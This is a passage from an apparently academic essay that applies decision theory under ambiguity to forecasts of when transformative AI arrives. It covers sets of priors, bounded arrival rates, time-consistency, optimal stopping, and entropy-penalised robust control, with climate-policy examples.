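One proposed explanation is that people answer from a set of priors. When asked when the chance reaches 50%, they name the earliest date at which any prior in their set reaches it, but when asked for the chance by a given date, they give the lowest probability in the set. Someone whose set consisted of the three August forecasts would answer the first question with November 2027, when Kokotajlo's curve reaches 50%. If asked for the probability by November 2027, the same person would give Lifland's figure of about 16%. The answer to the probability question makes AI seem further away, as it did in the surveys.

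The explanation fits the direction of the effect, but it assumes that people use the early end of their set for one question and the late end for the other, which the theory of sets of priors does not require. One person who claimed to hold many unweighted distributions said that their answer would come from somewhere in the middle, depending partly on the wording of the question. The numbers in the question may also simply influence people's answers.

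A survey could test the idea by asking some respondents for the probability that the event will happen by a given year, and others for the probability that it will not. If everyone gave the lowest figure in their set, the two answers would add up to less than 100%. With the August forecasts and a date of January 2028, they would be 19% and 47%.

In the meantime, anyone who builds a set from survey answers has to decide whether to include both forms. Including both widens the interval, and some of that width may reflect how people respond to questions rather than what they believe about AI.

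### Who belongs in the set

Forecasters with extreme views have the most influence on the worst-case rule, and their place in the set is the hardest to justify. *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* argues that no sharp line separates plausible distributions from implausible ones. Moving the line slightly adds or removes the most extreme distributions first, so a decision that depends on them depends on an arbitrary choice. A contributor to *What determines membership of the representor in the UEV model?* replied to a similar challenge that nobody has a complete standard for setting probabilities, whether precise or imprecise. That is fair, but vagueness about a distant outlier matters much more when taking the minimum than when averaging.

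Track records offer a less arbitrary test, though only an indirect one. Sarma and colleagues noted that no AGI forecast has yet resolved, so nobody can check whether events given a 30% probability happened 30% of the time. Forecasts of shorter-term progress have resolved, and Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with the previous eighteen months of progress. Todd found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. Someone who expected the leaders' six-month predictions to take six to eighteen months would have done well.

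The forecasts for mathematics had large errors. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of these problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations, in September 2026. Todd himself predicted in August 2025 that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, by the end of 2026. The score reached 94% by September 2026.

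A decision-maker might use such results to remove forecasters who expected slower progress, which would raise the lower probability of early arrival. Whether this is justified depends on how closely short-term progress is related to the milestone. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later. But a forecaster who thinks benchmarks measure the wrong things can predict high scores and still expect human-level AI to take decades, so fast progress on benchmarks does not count against that forecaster.

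The AI 2027 team has a better record than most, but that record does not consistently point to earlier or later dates. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, and they later raised this to about 75%. Their forecasts have since moved much earlier. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. By August it was November 2027. His median had therefore moved about two years, almost as much as the gap between his and Lifland's medians in August. A set containing only the latest forecasts would not allow for another change of that size.

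A decision-maker facing a particular choice may only need to know whose forecast could change it. If "near" means an automated coder by January 2030 and the threshold is 1/3, adding a forecaster to the set can change the choice only if that person gives "near" a probability below 1/3. Mowshowitz is unlikely to do so, since he would be surprised, though not shocked, to see nothing close to a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2028 without a deliberate slowdown. Some of the Forecasting Research Institute's panellists may give a probability that low, but the panel's published forecasts do not cover this milestone. A decision-maker who wants to rely on the August set could ask those panellists directly about the automated coder, then judge whether the reasons of anyone below 1/3 are good enough to let that person's forecast determine the choice in Table 1.

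## An arrival rate known only within bounds

A set made of published forecasts depends on whose forecasts go into it. A decision-maker can instead build the set from a judgement about the arrival rate, or hazard, which is the chance per unit of time that AI arrives now, given that it has not arrived yet. Suppose the decision-maker will say only that this rate lies between a and b.

The examples below use a = 0.05 and b = 0.30 per year. This is roughly the range covered by Halstead's August forecast for an automated coder, whose published points imply an average rate of about 0.27 a year until January 2030, 0.14 from then until 2035, and 0.05 from 2035 to 2050. A rate of 0.30 gives a 26% chance of arrival within a year, rather than 30%, because AI can arrive only once.

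### What the two bounds imply

Let S(t) be the chance of no arrival by time t, and let exp(x) stand for e raised to the power x.

1. In a short time dt, S(t) shrinks by the fraction h·dt, where h is the current rate. So S(t) = exp(−H), where H is the rate added up from now until t. Since H is at least a·t and at most b·t, S(t) lies between exp(−bt) and exp(−at).
2. The expected date is the area under the curve S(t), because each short interval adds dt to the wait with probability S(t). The area under exp(−ht) is 1/h, so the expected date lies between 1/b and 1/a.
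3. Suppose a prize of 1 is paid on arrival and the decision-maker discounts the future at rate r. At a constant rate h, the prize is worth the sum of exp(−rt)·h·exp(−ht) over all dates, which is h/(h + r). This rises with h, so the value lies between a/(a + r) and b/(b + r).

| | Rate 0.05 | Rate 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| No arrival within 5 years | 78% | 22% |
| Arrival within 5 years | 22% | 78% |
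| Expected date | 20 years | 3.3 years |
| Prize of 1 on arrival, r = 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.86 |

(The first two rows mirror each other by coincidence.)

If a = 0, AI might never arrive, so the expected date has no upper limit and the prize has a lowest value of 0. If b has no upper limit, AI might arrive at once, so any plan that takes time has a lowest value of 0. If a is positive, the payoff −T has a lower envelope of −1/a, which is −20 here, whereas under contamination it had no lower limit.

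The cut-off for "near" determines whether all priors in the set lead to the same choice in Tables 1 and 2. If "near" means within five years, the probability of near arrival ranges from 22% to 78%, which includes the threshold of 1/3. The better choice depends on the prior for any cut-off between about 1.4 and 8.1 years. For shorter cut-offs the upper probability is below 1/3, and for longer ones the lower probability is above 1/3.

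The worst arrival rate depends on the plan. A research programme that needs five years and is worth 1 if it finishes before AI arrives has an expected value of exp(−5h), which is lowest at h = b, where it is 0.22. A plan that pays only on arrival, such as the prize, has its lowest value at h = a. A cautious person who holds both plans therefore can't use a single "pessimistic" arrival rate to evaluate them.

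### One unknown rate, or a rate that moves

"The rate lies between 0.05 and 0.30" can describe two different sets of priors. In the constant-rate set, the rate is a fixed but unknown number in that range. In the moving-rate set, the rate may change over time in any way, as long as it stays in the range.

The two sets agree on everything in the table above. Even when the rate moves, S(t) stays between the two constant-rate curves at every date, so any payoff that only rises or only falls with the arrival date has its extremes at a constant a or a constant b. They disagree about plans that depend on a window. Consider a ticket that pays 1 if AI arrives between years 2 and 5, and nothing otherwise. With a constant rate its expected value is exp(−2h) − exp(−5h), which is lowest at h = 0.05:

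0.905 − 0.779 = 0.126.

With a moving rate, AI can be likely to arrive too early for the ticket and then, if it doesn't, unlikely to arrive in time. The worst path has a rate of 0.30 for two years and 0.05 for the next three:

exp(−0.6) × (1 − exp(−0.15)) = 0.549 × 0.139 = 0.076.

| Window ticket | Lowest expected value | Highest expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Constant-rate set | 0.126 | 0.326 |
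| Moving-rate set | 0.076 | 0.537 |

Let V be the lowest expected value of a plan if AI has not arrived yet, and let R be what the plan would yield if AI arrived now. Over a short interval dt, an arrival rate of h changes the expected value by h·dt·(R − V). The worst rate is therefore the lower bound a if arrival now would raise the plan's value (R > V), and the upper bound b if it would lower it (R < V). Before year 2, arrival makes the ticket worthless, so the worst rate is 0.30. From year 2 to year 5, arrival pays 1, which is more than the ticket is worth before arrival, so the worst rate is 0.05.

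Two papers from 2026 reach the same rule in harder settings. In *Robust Control for Marked Point Processes under Transition-Rate Uncertainty*, Desmettre and Hornung (2026) studied insurers who know the rates of death, disability and recovery only within bounds, and let those rates depend on a customer's whole history. The worst case depends on each transition's sum at risk, the amount by which the transition changes the reserve the insurer must hold. It takes the upper bound for a transition that increases the reserve and the lower bound for one that reduces it. The worst case is therefore high death rates for an insurer selling life cover and low death rates for one selling pensions.

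*Robust Ergodic Control of Jump-Diffusion Systems under Drift and Intensity Uncertainty* (Azze, D'Auria and Ferrari, 2026) considers a manager who keeps a stock or cash balance within limits despite sudden shocks to it. The frequency of shocks may differ from its estimate by up to a fixed percentage. Other models penalise departures from the estimate instead of, or as well as, bounding them. The worst frequency is the highest one allowed at stock levels where a shock would raise the manager's expected costs, and the lowest one allowed at other levels. In the paper's numerical examples, uncertainty about the frequency of shocks makes the manager wait considerably longer before stepping in.

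In both papers, the worst-case rate switches between the bounds and never takes a value in between. If the rate must be constant, however, the worst case can lie between them. For example, if b were 0.5, the worst constant rate for someone who loses money when AI arrives between years 2 and 5 would be about 0.31.

### Stages on the way to arrival

Transformative AI may come in stages, with an automated coder first and a superhuman AI researcher later, and a ban or a war could set progress back. A Markov chain can model this process as moves between states, with probabilities that depend only on the present state. An imprecise Markov chain is a set of such processes whose probabilities are known only within bounds. T is a hitting time, the time when the process first reaches a target state.

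In *Imprecise Continuous-Time Markov Chains*, Krak, De Bock and Siebes (2016) give the example of a person who falls ill and recovers. Their model allows the rate of falling ill to vary with the season, or with past illness if the person can become immune, provided it stays within its interval. They warn that the resulting bounds will probably be too wide for someone who is sure the true rates are constant.

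That warning does not apply to some questions. Krak, T'Joens and De Bock (2019), in *Hitting Times and Probabilities for Imprecise Markov Chains*, proved that constant and changing chances give the same bounds on the expected hitting time and on the probability of ever reaching the target. Their proof covers any finite number of states and allows setbacks, but assumes that the chances of leaving each state can vary independently of those for the other states. Krak (2022), in *Hitting Times for Continuous-Time Imprecise-Markov Chains*, extended the result on expected times to continuous time, for cases where every process in the set can reach the target. A forecaster who wants only the earliest and latest expected date can therefore calculate with constant rates, even if the rates change. For other quantities, such as the value of the window ticket, constant and changing chances can give different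 bounds, because the worst chances may change from step to step.

In a single finite Markov chain with constant transition probabilities, AI is certain to arrive eventually exactly when its expected arrival date is finite. For a set of chains, Sangalli, Quaeghebeur and Krak (2026) proved in *Relation between Hitting Times and Probabilities for Imprecise Markov Chains* that the latest expected date is finite exactly when the lower probability of eventual arrival is 1. The corresponding equivalence between a finite earliest expected date and an upper probability of 1 can fail.

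In a version of their counterexample, AI arrives each year with probability 1/n, and some event permanently blocks it with probability 1/n², where n can be any whole number of at least 2. The chance that AI ever arrives is n/(n + 1), which is 67% for n = 2 and 99% for n = 100. This chance approaches 1 as n grows, so the upper probability is 1. But under every process in the set there is some chance that AI never arrives, so the expected date is always infinite.

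### When waiting overturns the plan

The choice between the constant-rate and moving-rate sets also affects whether a decision-maker will stick to a plan. Suppose that if AI has not arrived by year 2, the holder of the window ticket may swap it then for a guaranteed payment of 0.2.

| Lowest expected value | Keep the ticket | Swap in year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant-rate set, today | 0.126 | 0.110 |
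| Moving-rate set, today | 0.076 | 0.110 |
| Either set, in year 2, if AI has not arrived | 0.139 | 0.200 |

With the constant-rate set, the holder plans today to keep the ticket but will want to swap it in year 2. The swap looks poor today because a rate of 0.30 gives AI a 45% chance of arriving before the swap can happen. If AI has not arrived by year 2, that risk is gone, and the remaining worry is a rate of 0.05, which lowers only the ticket's value. If AI arrives before year 2, both plans yield nothing. Swapping will therefore look at least as good as keeping whatever the holder learns by year 2, yet the holder prefers keeping today, which could not happen with a single prior.

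Epstein and Schneider (2002), in *Recursive Multiple-Priors*, identified rectangularity as the condition that rules out such reversals. One can build a new prior by combining one prior's probabilities for the next piece of news with the later probabilities that any prior in the set gives after each possible piece of news. The later probabilities may come from a different prior for each piece of news. The set is rectangular if it already contains every prior built this way. They showed that, for a person who obeys Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms at every date, preferences are consistent over time if and only if the set is rectangular and the person updates each prior by Bayes' theorem.

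The constant-rate set fails this test. Pasting two years at a rate of 0.30 to three years at 0.05 produces a prior outside the set, and that prior gives the ticket its value of 0.076. The moving-rate set contains all such combinations, and with it the holder prefers the swap both today and in year 2.

Any set of priors has a smallest rectangular set containing it. If the only news is whether AI has arrived, the moving-rate set is the smallest rectangular set containing the constant-rate set. Different news can require a different enlargement, so rectangularity depends on what the decision-maker expects to learn and when. *Minimax theorems for American options in incomplete markets without time-consistency* (2017) shows that, under some technical conditions, a set is time-consistent exactly when taking the minimum step by step gives the same answer as taking it once over the whole period.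 For the ticket and the constant-rate set, taking the minimum step by step gives 0.076, while taking it once gives 0.126.

### Deciding when to stop

Many decisions about AI involve timing, such as when to publish a safety method or stop collecting evidence. The economist Frank Riedel worked out how to choose a stopping time under the worst-case rule, and *Reflected Backward Stochastic Difference Equations with Finite State and their applications* (2010) sets out his method. It works backward from the last possible date, when the value is the payoff from stopping. At each earlier date, the value is the larger of the payoff from stopping then and the lowest expectation, across the set of priors, of the next date's value. The best plan is to stop as soon as stopping is at least as good as continuing.

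Suppose a safety project is worth n if a team releases it after n years, and 0 if AI arrives first. Early arrival makes waiting worse, so the worst case is the highest rate, 0.30, which leaves a 74% chance that AI doesn't arrive in the next year. After two years, waiting another year is worth 0.74 × 3 = 2.2, which is more than the 2 from releasing immediately. After three years, waiting is worth 0.74 × 4, just under 3, so the team should release. At a rate of 0.05, the team would wait twenty years.

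Riedel's method requires a time-consistent set. For the ticket, it selects the swap, with a value of 0.110. This is correct for the moving-rate set, but for the constant-rate set, keeping the ticket has the highest lower envelope today, at 0.126.

*General Optimal Stopping without Time Consistency* (2026) proposes the latest "approachable" stopping time as the solution for people whose preferences do change. A stopping time is approachable if, at every earlier moment, the person's preferences at that moment favor continuing to some later time within the plan over stopping at once. The ticket holder would then swap in year 2, because waiting longer would mean turning down a swap that they will by then prefer.

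Rectangularity helps the worst-case rule but not every rule that uses a set of priors. *Optimal Stopping under Model Ambiguity* (2019) points out that Hurwicz weighting can still produce reversals. This happens with the ticket if the lowest and highest expected values have equal weight, the rate may move, and the swap pays 0.4. Today keeping is worth 0.31 and swapping 0.29, but in year 2 keeping is worth 0.37 and swapping 0.40.

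### Waiting without learning

If ten years pass without AI, the chance of arrival in the next five years still ranges from 22% to 78% under the moving-rate set with fixed bounds. The same is true of the constant-rate set, because at a constant rate that chance doesn't depend on how many years have already passed. This is the belief inertia that Vallinder described, but with a narrower range of probabilities.

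The constant-rate set can support learning if the decision-maker adds weights. Someone who starts with equal probabilities for rates of 0.05 and 0.30 gives a 50% chance of arrival within the next five years. After ten years without AI, that chance falls to 26%, because such a wait is much less likely under the higher rate. With Halpern and Leung's weights, the weight on the higher rate would also fall, to 8% of the weight on the lower one.

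No such repair works for the moving-rate set. For every possible future path of the rate, the set contains a prior that combines that path with a past rate of 0.05, the rate that best explains ten years without AI. Those ten years therefore support all future paths equally well, and a path that jumps to 0.30 tomorrow keeps its full weight.

A rectangular set of priors need not use the same interval of probabilities at every date. Epstein and Schneider's simplest example does, but they also describe sets in which the interval depends on what has happened. Davidson's priors could supply such intervals for AI. If the first-trial probability is between 1/1,000 and 1/100, then after n years of failure the chance of success in the next year is between 1/(1,000 + n) and 1/(100 + n). A rectangular set built from those yearly intervals has an upper bound that falls with each failure. Someone who wants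 consistent plans and also wants the probabilities to respond to years of failure has to let the bounds change with the evidence.

### Priors that nobody believes

The obvious objection to enlarging a set of priors to make it rectangular is that the new priors may not reflect anyone's beliefs. Epstein and Schneider give an example themselves, using Ellsberg's urn with blue and green balls in place of black and yellow. In it, the probability of blue lies between 1/6 and 1/2, and the person first learns whether the ball is green and only later its exact colour. The person initially prefers to bet on "blue or green", whose lowest probability is 2/3, over "red or green", whose lowest probability is 1/2. After learning that the ball is not green, the same person prefers red, whose lowest probability is now 0.40, to blue, whose lowest is 0.33.

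The smallest rectangular set removes the conflict by reversing the first choice. It lowers the value of "blue or green" to 0.44 and leaves "red or green" at 0.50. To do so, it has to include priors that put the probability of red anywhere from 0.20 to 0.56, although everyone knows that exactly a third of the balls are red.

Epstein and Schneider accept that consistency is problematic in this case. They defend it in general by arguing that the set of priors used for choosing can be larger than the set of probability laws the person thinks possible, because it also reflects the person's reasoning backwards from later choices to earlier ones. On this view, someone could be sure that AI has a constant arrival rate and still use the moving-rate set to make decisions.

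Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, criticize the condition on other grounds. They note that it holds in Ellsberg's urn when news settles all of the doubt or none of it, but fails when news settles only part. They argue that a theory of rational choice should apply to whatever information people get and should not exclude the difficult cases. They also deny that sets of priors should be called "beliefs" if people update them for reasons other than new facts.

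They have the same complaint about a rival proposal by Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff, which keeps plans consistent by dropping priors that would overturn them. To keep the ticket in year 2, its holder could drop every constant rate below about 0.074. But two years without AI are evidence for low rates, so the holder would be dropping the priors that had predicted best.

Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, a reply to Al-Najjar and Weinstein, treats all this as a trade-off and not a refutation. A theory can have any two of the following in full:

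- freedom to represent any attitude to ambiguity;
- choices that depend only on what can still happen;
- plans that people will carry out.

Rectangularity gives up some of that freedom. Siniscalchi prefers to drop the guarantee that people will carry out their plans, and to assume that they foresee their own changes of mind. A ticket holder with the constant-rate set would then pay up to 0.016 today to have the swap withdrawn. Such people may also refuse free information, which Al-Najjar and Weinstein consider absurd. Siniscalchi answers that the information keeps its value, but that the ability to commit to a plan can be worth more.

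Bastianello, Faro and Santos (2021), in *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality*, directly defend enlarging the set. Their decision-maker starts with a group of experts and adds imaginary ones until the set is rectangular, as a precaution against sure regret. Someone who plans to keep the ticket, for example, already knows that nothing they could learn by year 2 will make them glad of the plan, and that some news would make them regret it.

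The drawback of the precaution may be larger than it looks. Marinacci, Principi and Stanca (2023), in *Recursive Preferences and Ambiguity Attitudes*, showed that valuing plans step by step restricts people's attitudes to ambiguity in any such model, not only under the worst-case rule. In problems about consumption over time, this restriction implies that a person's aversion to ambiguity stays the same however well off they are.

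The complaint about unbelievable priors is weaker for AI arrival dates than for the urn. The number of red balls is fixed, but the rate of AI progress depends on investment, regulation and discoveries, all of which can change quickly. Halpern raised this point against Davidson's constant chance of success. The timing is hard to believe, though, because the worst path for the ticket drops from 0.30 to 0.05 exactly when the window opens, and nothing in AI development depends on the ticket's terms.

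A decision-maker could exclude such paths by limiting how fast the rate can change. If it can change by at most 0.05 a year, the ticket's lowest expected value is about 0.112, much closer to the constant-rate figure than to 0.076. But the limited set is no longer rectangular, and the reversal over the swap returns. If the holder can commit today, for instance by signing a contract that excludes the swap, the reversal does no harm and the limited set describes their beliefs better. Otherwise, they must either use the moving-rate set or expect to change their mind in year 2.

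## Climate planning with uncertain tipping points and breakthroughs

Hard bounds on an arrival rate can allow a rate of 0.30 a year and exclude 0.31, although nobody knows the limit that precisely. Climate economists have borrowed a softer method from macroeconomics, in which the planner considers every rate but penalizes those further from a best guess more heavily. They have applied this method and related ones to tipping points, at which warming sets off a lasting change in the climate, and to breakthroughs in clean technology. Like transformative AI, these events have uncertain dates that depend partly on what people do beforehand.

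### A cost for leaving the best guess

The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent adapted the method from control theory, where engineers design systems that still work if the model behind them is somewhat wrong. Their decision-maker has a baseline distribution P but suspects that it is mistaken. For each plan, an imaginary opponent chooses another distribution Q under which the plan does badly. The opponent pays for the choice in proportion to the relative entropy of Q from P:

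R(Q, P) = the sum, over all circumstances, of Q × log(Q/P),

where log is the natural logarithm. Relative entropy is 0 when Q equals P and positive otherwise. The value of a payoff f is then the lowest value, over every Q, of

E_Q(f) + xi · R(Q, P).

The positive number xi (the Greek letter ξ) sets the penalty for departing from the baseline P. When xi is very large, the result is close to the expected value under P, and as xi approaches 0, it approaches the worst outcome possible under P. For any xi in between, the worst Q multiplies the baseline probability of each circumstance by exp(−f/xi) and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1, which gives a value of −xi · log E_P(exp(−f/xi)).

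Suppose the baseline probability of "near" is 0.2 and xi = 1. In Table 2, where not preparing yields −3 if AI is near and 0 if it is far, the worst-case probability of "near" is 0.83 and the value of not preparing is −1.57. Preparing is better because it yields −1, although the baseline alone would favour not preparing. In Table 1, where preparing yields 3 if AI is near and 0 if it is far, the worst-case probability of "near" is 0.01 and the value of preparing is 0.21. Not preparing is better because it yields 1. The choice still depends on how good each circumstance is in itself, as it did with a fixed set of priors.

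*Robust Control and Model Misspecification* (Hansen, Sargent and colleagues, 2006) connects this method to Gilboa and Schmeidler's worst-case rule through the entropy ball, the set of all distributions whose relative entropy from P is at most some radius r. This ball is a set of priors, so the lowest expected value over it is a lower envelope. For any one payoff, each penalty weight xi has a matching radius that produces the same worst-case distribution.

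The two methods can rank options differently because the matching radius depends on the payoff. In the example above, xi = 1 matches a radius of 0.93 for not preparing in Table 2, but 0.17 for preparing in Table 1. The larger ball allows probabilities of "near" from 0 to 0.83, and the smaller one allows 0.01 to 0.46. QuantEcon's *Risk and Model Uncertainty* therefore lists the two separately, as "constraint" preferences (a fixed ball) and "multiplier" preferences (a fixed penalty weight). *Aversion to ambiguity and model misspecification in dynamic stochastic environments* (Hansen and Miao, 2018) places entropy penalties in a wider family called variational preferences.

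Relative entropy is infinite if Q gives some probability to a date that P rules out, so the method cannot correct for dates that the baseline wrongly excludes. It works better for the payoff −T, whose lower envelope was minus infinity under any contamination. With a baseline arrival rate of 0.05 a year, the expected value is −20, and the value with xi = 40 is −28. The value is minus infinity if xi is 20 or less, but an entropy ball of any finite radius gives a finite value.

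### The worst-case arrival rate

Let h be the baseline rate of an event, V the value of the planner's situation before it happens, and W the value just after. The opponent can multiply the rate by any factor g.

1. Over a short time dt, the event has probability h·g·dt, so it changes the expected value by h·g·dt·(W − V).
2. The relative entropy has two parts. The possibility that the event happens contributes h·g·dt·log g, and the possibility that it does not contributes approximately h·dt·(1 − g). The opponent therefore pays xi·h·dt·(1 − g + g·log g), which is 0 when g = 1.
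3. The sum of the two amounts is lowest where its derivative with respect to g is 0, that is, where W − V + xi·log g = 0. Hence

worst-case rate = h × exp(−(W − V)/xi).

| Event, with xi = 1 and a baseline rate of 0.05 | Factor | Worst-case rate | Expected wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain of 1 | 0.37 | 0.018 | 54 years |
| No change in value | 1 | 0.05 | 20 years |
| Loss of 1 | 2.72 | 0.136 | 7 years |

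A planner who uses this rule acts as if good breakthroughs come late and disasters come early. The shift in the assumed rate grows with the stakes and shrinks as xi rises. With xi = 10, a gain of 1 lowers the assumed rate by only 10%. Hard bounds shift the rate in the same direction, but all the way to the bound, however small the stakes.

Past data rarely rule out shifts of this size. Twenty years without a breakthrough are only 1.9 times as likely at the table's slower rate as at the baseline rate. Twenty years without a disaster are stronger evidence, because they are 5.6 times as likely at the baseline rate as at the faster rate. But the formula does not use past data, so, as with the moving-rate set, a long quiet period changes the result only if the planner revises the baseline.

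### Research spending before a clean-energy breakthrough

*Uncertainty, Social Valuation, and Climate Change Policy* (Barnett, Brock and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula in a model of the world economy. An imaginary planner divides output between consumption, ordinary investment and research into green technology, and chooses how much carbon to emit. The planner is waiting for two events.

The first is a technological discovery, such as practical nuclear fusion, that ends emissions from production. Its arrival rate is proportional to a stock of knowledge, which research increases. The second is news about damage. At some point between 1.5 and 2.5°C of warming, the planner learns which of twenty damage curves is true, and therefore how much damage further warming will do. The news itself causes no damage. Its arrival rate rises with temperature, so emissions bring it closer.

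Barnett and colleagues also gave the planner 144 estimates of how much warming each tonne of carbon causes. *Risk ambiguity and misspecification* distinguishes doubt about how to weight a family of models from doubt about whether the models are right, and the planner has both. Changing the weights on the 144 estimates therefore carries its own penalty, separate from xi. The researchers set this second penalty so that, at the start, the worst case shifts the temperature path as much as xi alone would have.

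They chose not to calibrate xi, because they think society should decide how averse to uncertainty it is. Instead, they reported results for an infinite xi (the baseline), 0.1 and 0.05, and followed the statistician I. J. Good's 1952 suggestion to check whether the worst-case distributions looked reasonable. In a simpler version of the model with only the discovery, the median discovery date is 33 years away under the baseline, 43 years with xi = 0.1, and 66 years with xi = 0.05. In the full model, the chance that the discovery comes before the news about damage drops from 60% to 47% and then to 22% as xi falls. The average estimate of warming rises only slightly, from 1.86 to at most 1.95°C per trillion tonnes of carbon.

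This check is easier than judging xi directly. Someone who thinks a wait of 66 years is a plausible fear can accept xi = 0.05, and someone who finds it absurd can choose a higher value. The choice is still a matter of judgement, and it applies only to this model, since the same xi would produce different dates if the stakes were different. Observers also cannot tell from choices alone that a planner doubts the baseline. Apart from the weights on climate estimates, the results for xi = 0.1 and 0.05 match those for a planner who trusts the baseline completely but has risk-aversion coefficients of 11 and 21, respectively.

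| Planner's initial choices | Baseline | xi = 0.1 | xi = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green research, share of output | 0.63% | 1.44% | 3.34% |
| Emissions, billion tonnes of carbon a year | 9.32 | 9.01 | 8.48 |

Greater concern about uncertainty multiplies research spending by five but cuts emissions by only 9%. Doubt about the discovery accounts for most of both changes. With xi = 0.05, this doubt alone raises research spending to 2.23% of output. Doubt about damage alone raises it to 0.71%, and doubt about the productivity of ordinary capital lowers it slightly, to 0.58%.

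Barnett and colleagues use two opposing effects to explain why a planner who expects a discovery to come later spends more on finding it. The delay makes research less attractive, but a discovery also ends the planner's exposure to uncertain damage, which is worth more to a planner who worries more about uncertainty. As this worry grows (xi falls from infinity to 0.05), the planner's value before the discovery drops much further than the value after it, so the gain from a discovery grows.

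Research spending cannot keep rising indefinitely as xi falls and the planner's fears grow. After the opponent chooses g, the event contributes xi·h·(1 − exp(−(W − V)/xi)) per unit of time, so raising h by one unit is worth xi·(1 − exp(−(W − V)/xi)). This is less than xi, however large the gain W − V. A planner with extreme fears therefore has little reason to pay for a discovery that hardly ever arrives in the worst case. In the simpler model, research rises from 0.75% of output under the baseline to 2.88% with xi = 0.01, then falls to 1.55% with xi = 0.007.

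The planner starts research before the news about damage arrives. With xi = 0.1, median research spending just before the news is 3.1% of output. Just afterwards, spending ranges from 0.6% to 6.6% across the middle 80% of outcomes, because worse news makes a discovery more urgent. Median emissions fall by 10% to 12% when the news arrives.

The size of the effect on research depends heavily on one uncertain input, the share of output the world would lose by ending carbon emissions with present technology. Barnett and colleagues assumed 50%. When they used 10%, which is closer to the figures in other climate models, moving from the baseline to xi = 0.05 only about doubled research, from 0.31% to 0.64% of output. They present their figures as illustrations of how the effects work, and the direction of the change in research is better supported than its size.

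### Tipping points and a smoother kind of caution

Unlike a green discovery, a tipping point is something the planner wants to prevent. *Tipping Points and Ambiguity in the Economics of Climate Change* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2012) adds tipping points to DICE, the economist William Nordhaus's standard model of climate and growth. In the model, crossing an unknown temperature threshold permanently changes the climate system. In one version, each doubling of carbon dioxide then eventually causes 4, 5 or 6°C of warming instead of 3°C. In another, the oceans and land remove carbon dioxide from the air 25%, 50% or 75% more slowly.

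Lemoine and Traeger's planner treats the threshold as equally likely to lie anywhere between the highest temperature so far and 4.27°C. If the world has safely reached 1°C, the next tenth of a degree has about a 3% chance of crossing the threshold. If it has safely reached 3°C, that chance is about 8%, because the remaining range is narrower. In Davidson's priors for AGI, by contrast, each year without success made success in the next year less likely. Whether a past without the event should raise or lower its expected rate depends on what the forecaster is unsure about. The planner knows that the threshold is no higher than 4.27°C, while Davidson's forecaster does not know how hard the task is.

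Lemoine and Traeger identified two channels through which a possible tipping point affects policy:

- The marginal hazard effect: another tonne of emissions raises the chance of crossing the threshold.
- The differential welfare impact: another tonne does a different amount of harm after the crossing than before it.

In their model, the first channel matters far more. Without tipping points, the best carbon tax for 2015 is about $10 per tonne of carbon dioxide. The strongest tipping points raise it to between $13.50 and $14, and the largest increase in the main results is 45%.

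Lemoine and Traeger then added aversion to ambiguity. They used the smooth ambiguity model, which Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji proposed in 2005, rather than a minimum over priors. In this model, a decision-maker gives each prior a weight, calculates the expected utility under each one, applies a function that makes low results count for more, and takes the weighted average.

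Suppose two priors put the probability of "near" at 0.1 and 0.5, with equal weight. Not preparing in Table 2 then has an expected value of −0.3 or −1.5. The ordinary average is −0.9, which is better than the −1 from preparing. If the function −exp(−x) is applied to the two expected values before averaging, not preparing is equivalent to a certain −1.07, so preparing is better. Stronger aversion to ambiguity would move this figure towards the minimum of −1.5 but reach it only in the limit, so both priors always have some influence.

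This calculation gives the same number as minimizing over the weights with an entropy penalty and xi = 1. The worst case raises the weight on the second prior from 50% to 77%. Barnett and colleagues use this equivalence, which they credit to Hansen and Miao, for their 144 climate estimates. The smooth model and the entropy method therefore overlap when the doubt is about how to weight a list of priors. Both require more information than a set of priors alone, either weights on the priors or a baseline.

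In Lemoine and Traeger's simulations, ambiguity aversion changed the tax very little. On their scale of ambiguity aversion, 2 is neutral and 100 is extreme. For tipping points of medium strength, moving from 2 to 100 raised the 2015 tax by 6%. It raised the 2050 tax by 12% if the tipping point made the climate more sensitive to carbon dioxide and by 7% if it weakened the removal of carbon. *Ambiguous tipping points* (Lemoine and Traeger 2016), the published version of the work, also reports that ambiguity aversion increases the tax only slightly.

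Their analysis explains why the effect can have the opposite sign. An ambiguity-averse planner pays more to reduce the chance of crossing a tipping point when that chance is small in any one year, as it is in their simulations. If the chance is large and expensive to reduce, the planner may prefer to save resources for after the crossing, when they will be needed most.

These small percentages do not show that a minimum over a set of priors would also have little effect, because the planner in the simulations has a single distribution for the threshold and dislikes that uncertainty more than ordinary variation in the weather. Changing the distribution had a larger effect. When Lemoine and Traeger lowered the highest possible threshold from 4.27 to 3°C, the 2015 tax for the strongest tipping points rose as high as $16.50. If crossing the threshold earlier is always worse, a worst-case planner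 who allowed any upper limit from 3 to 9°C would use 3°C.

### Caution about costs, and caution about change

A tipping point is bad in every version of that model, so more caution tends to mean a higher tax. When several quantities are uncertain, caution about different ones can lead to different policies. KeAi's *Multiple climate ambiguities and optimal carbon emission abatement decisions* (2025) summarises a model by Peixin Liu, Hao Wang and Lihong Zhang, who also used smooth ambiguity. Without ambiguity, the best policy in their example cuts emissions by 51.5% from business as usual.

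| Quantity that the planner is ambiguity-averse about | Best cut in emissions |
|---|---|
| None | 51.5% |
| How strongly the climate responds to emissions | 56.9% |
| Economic damage from warming | 54.1% |
| Cost of cutting emissions | 48.8% |

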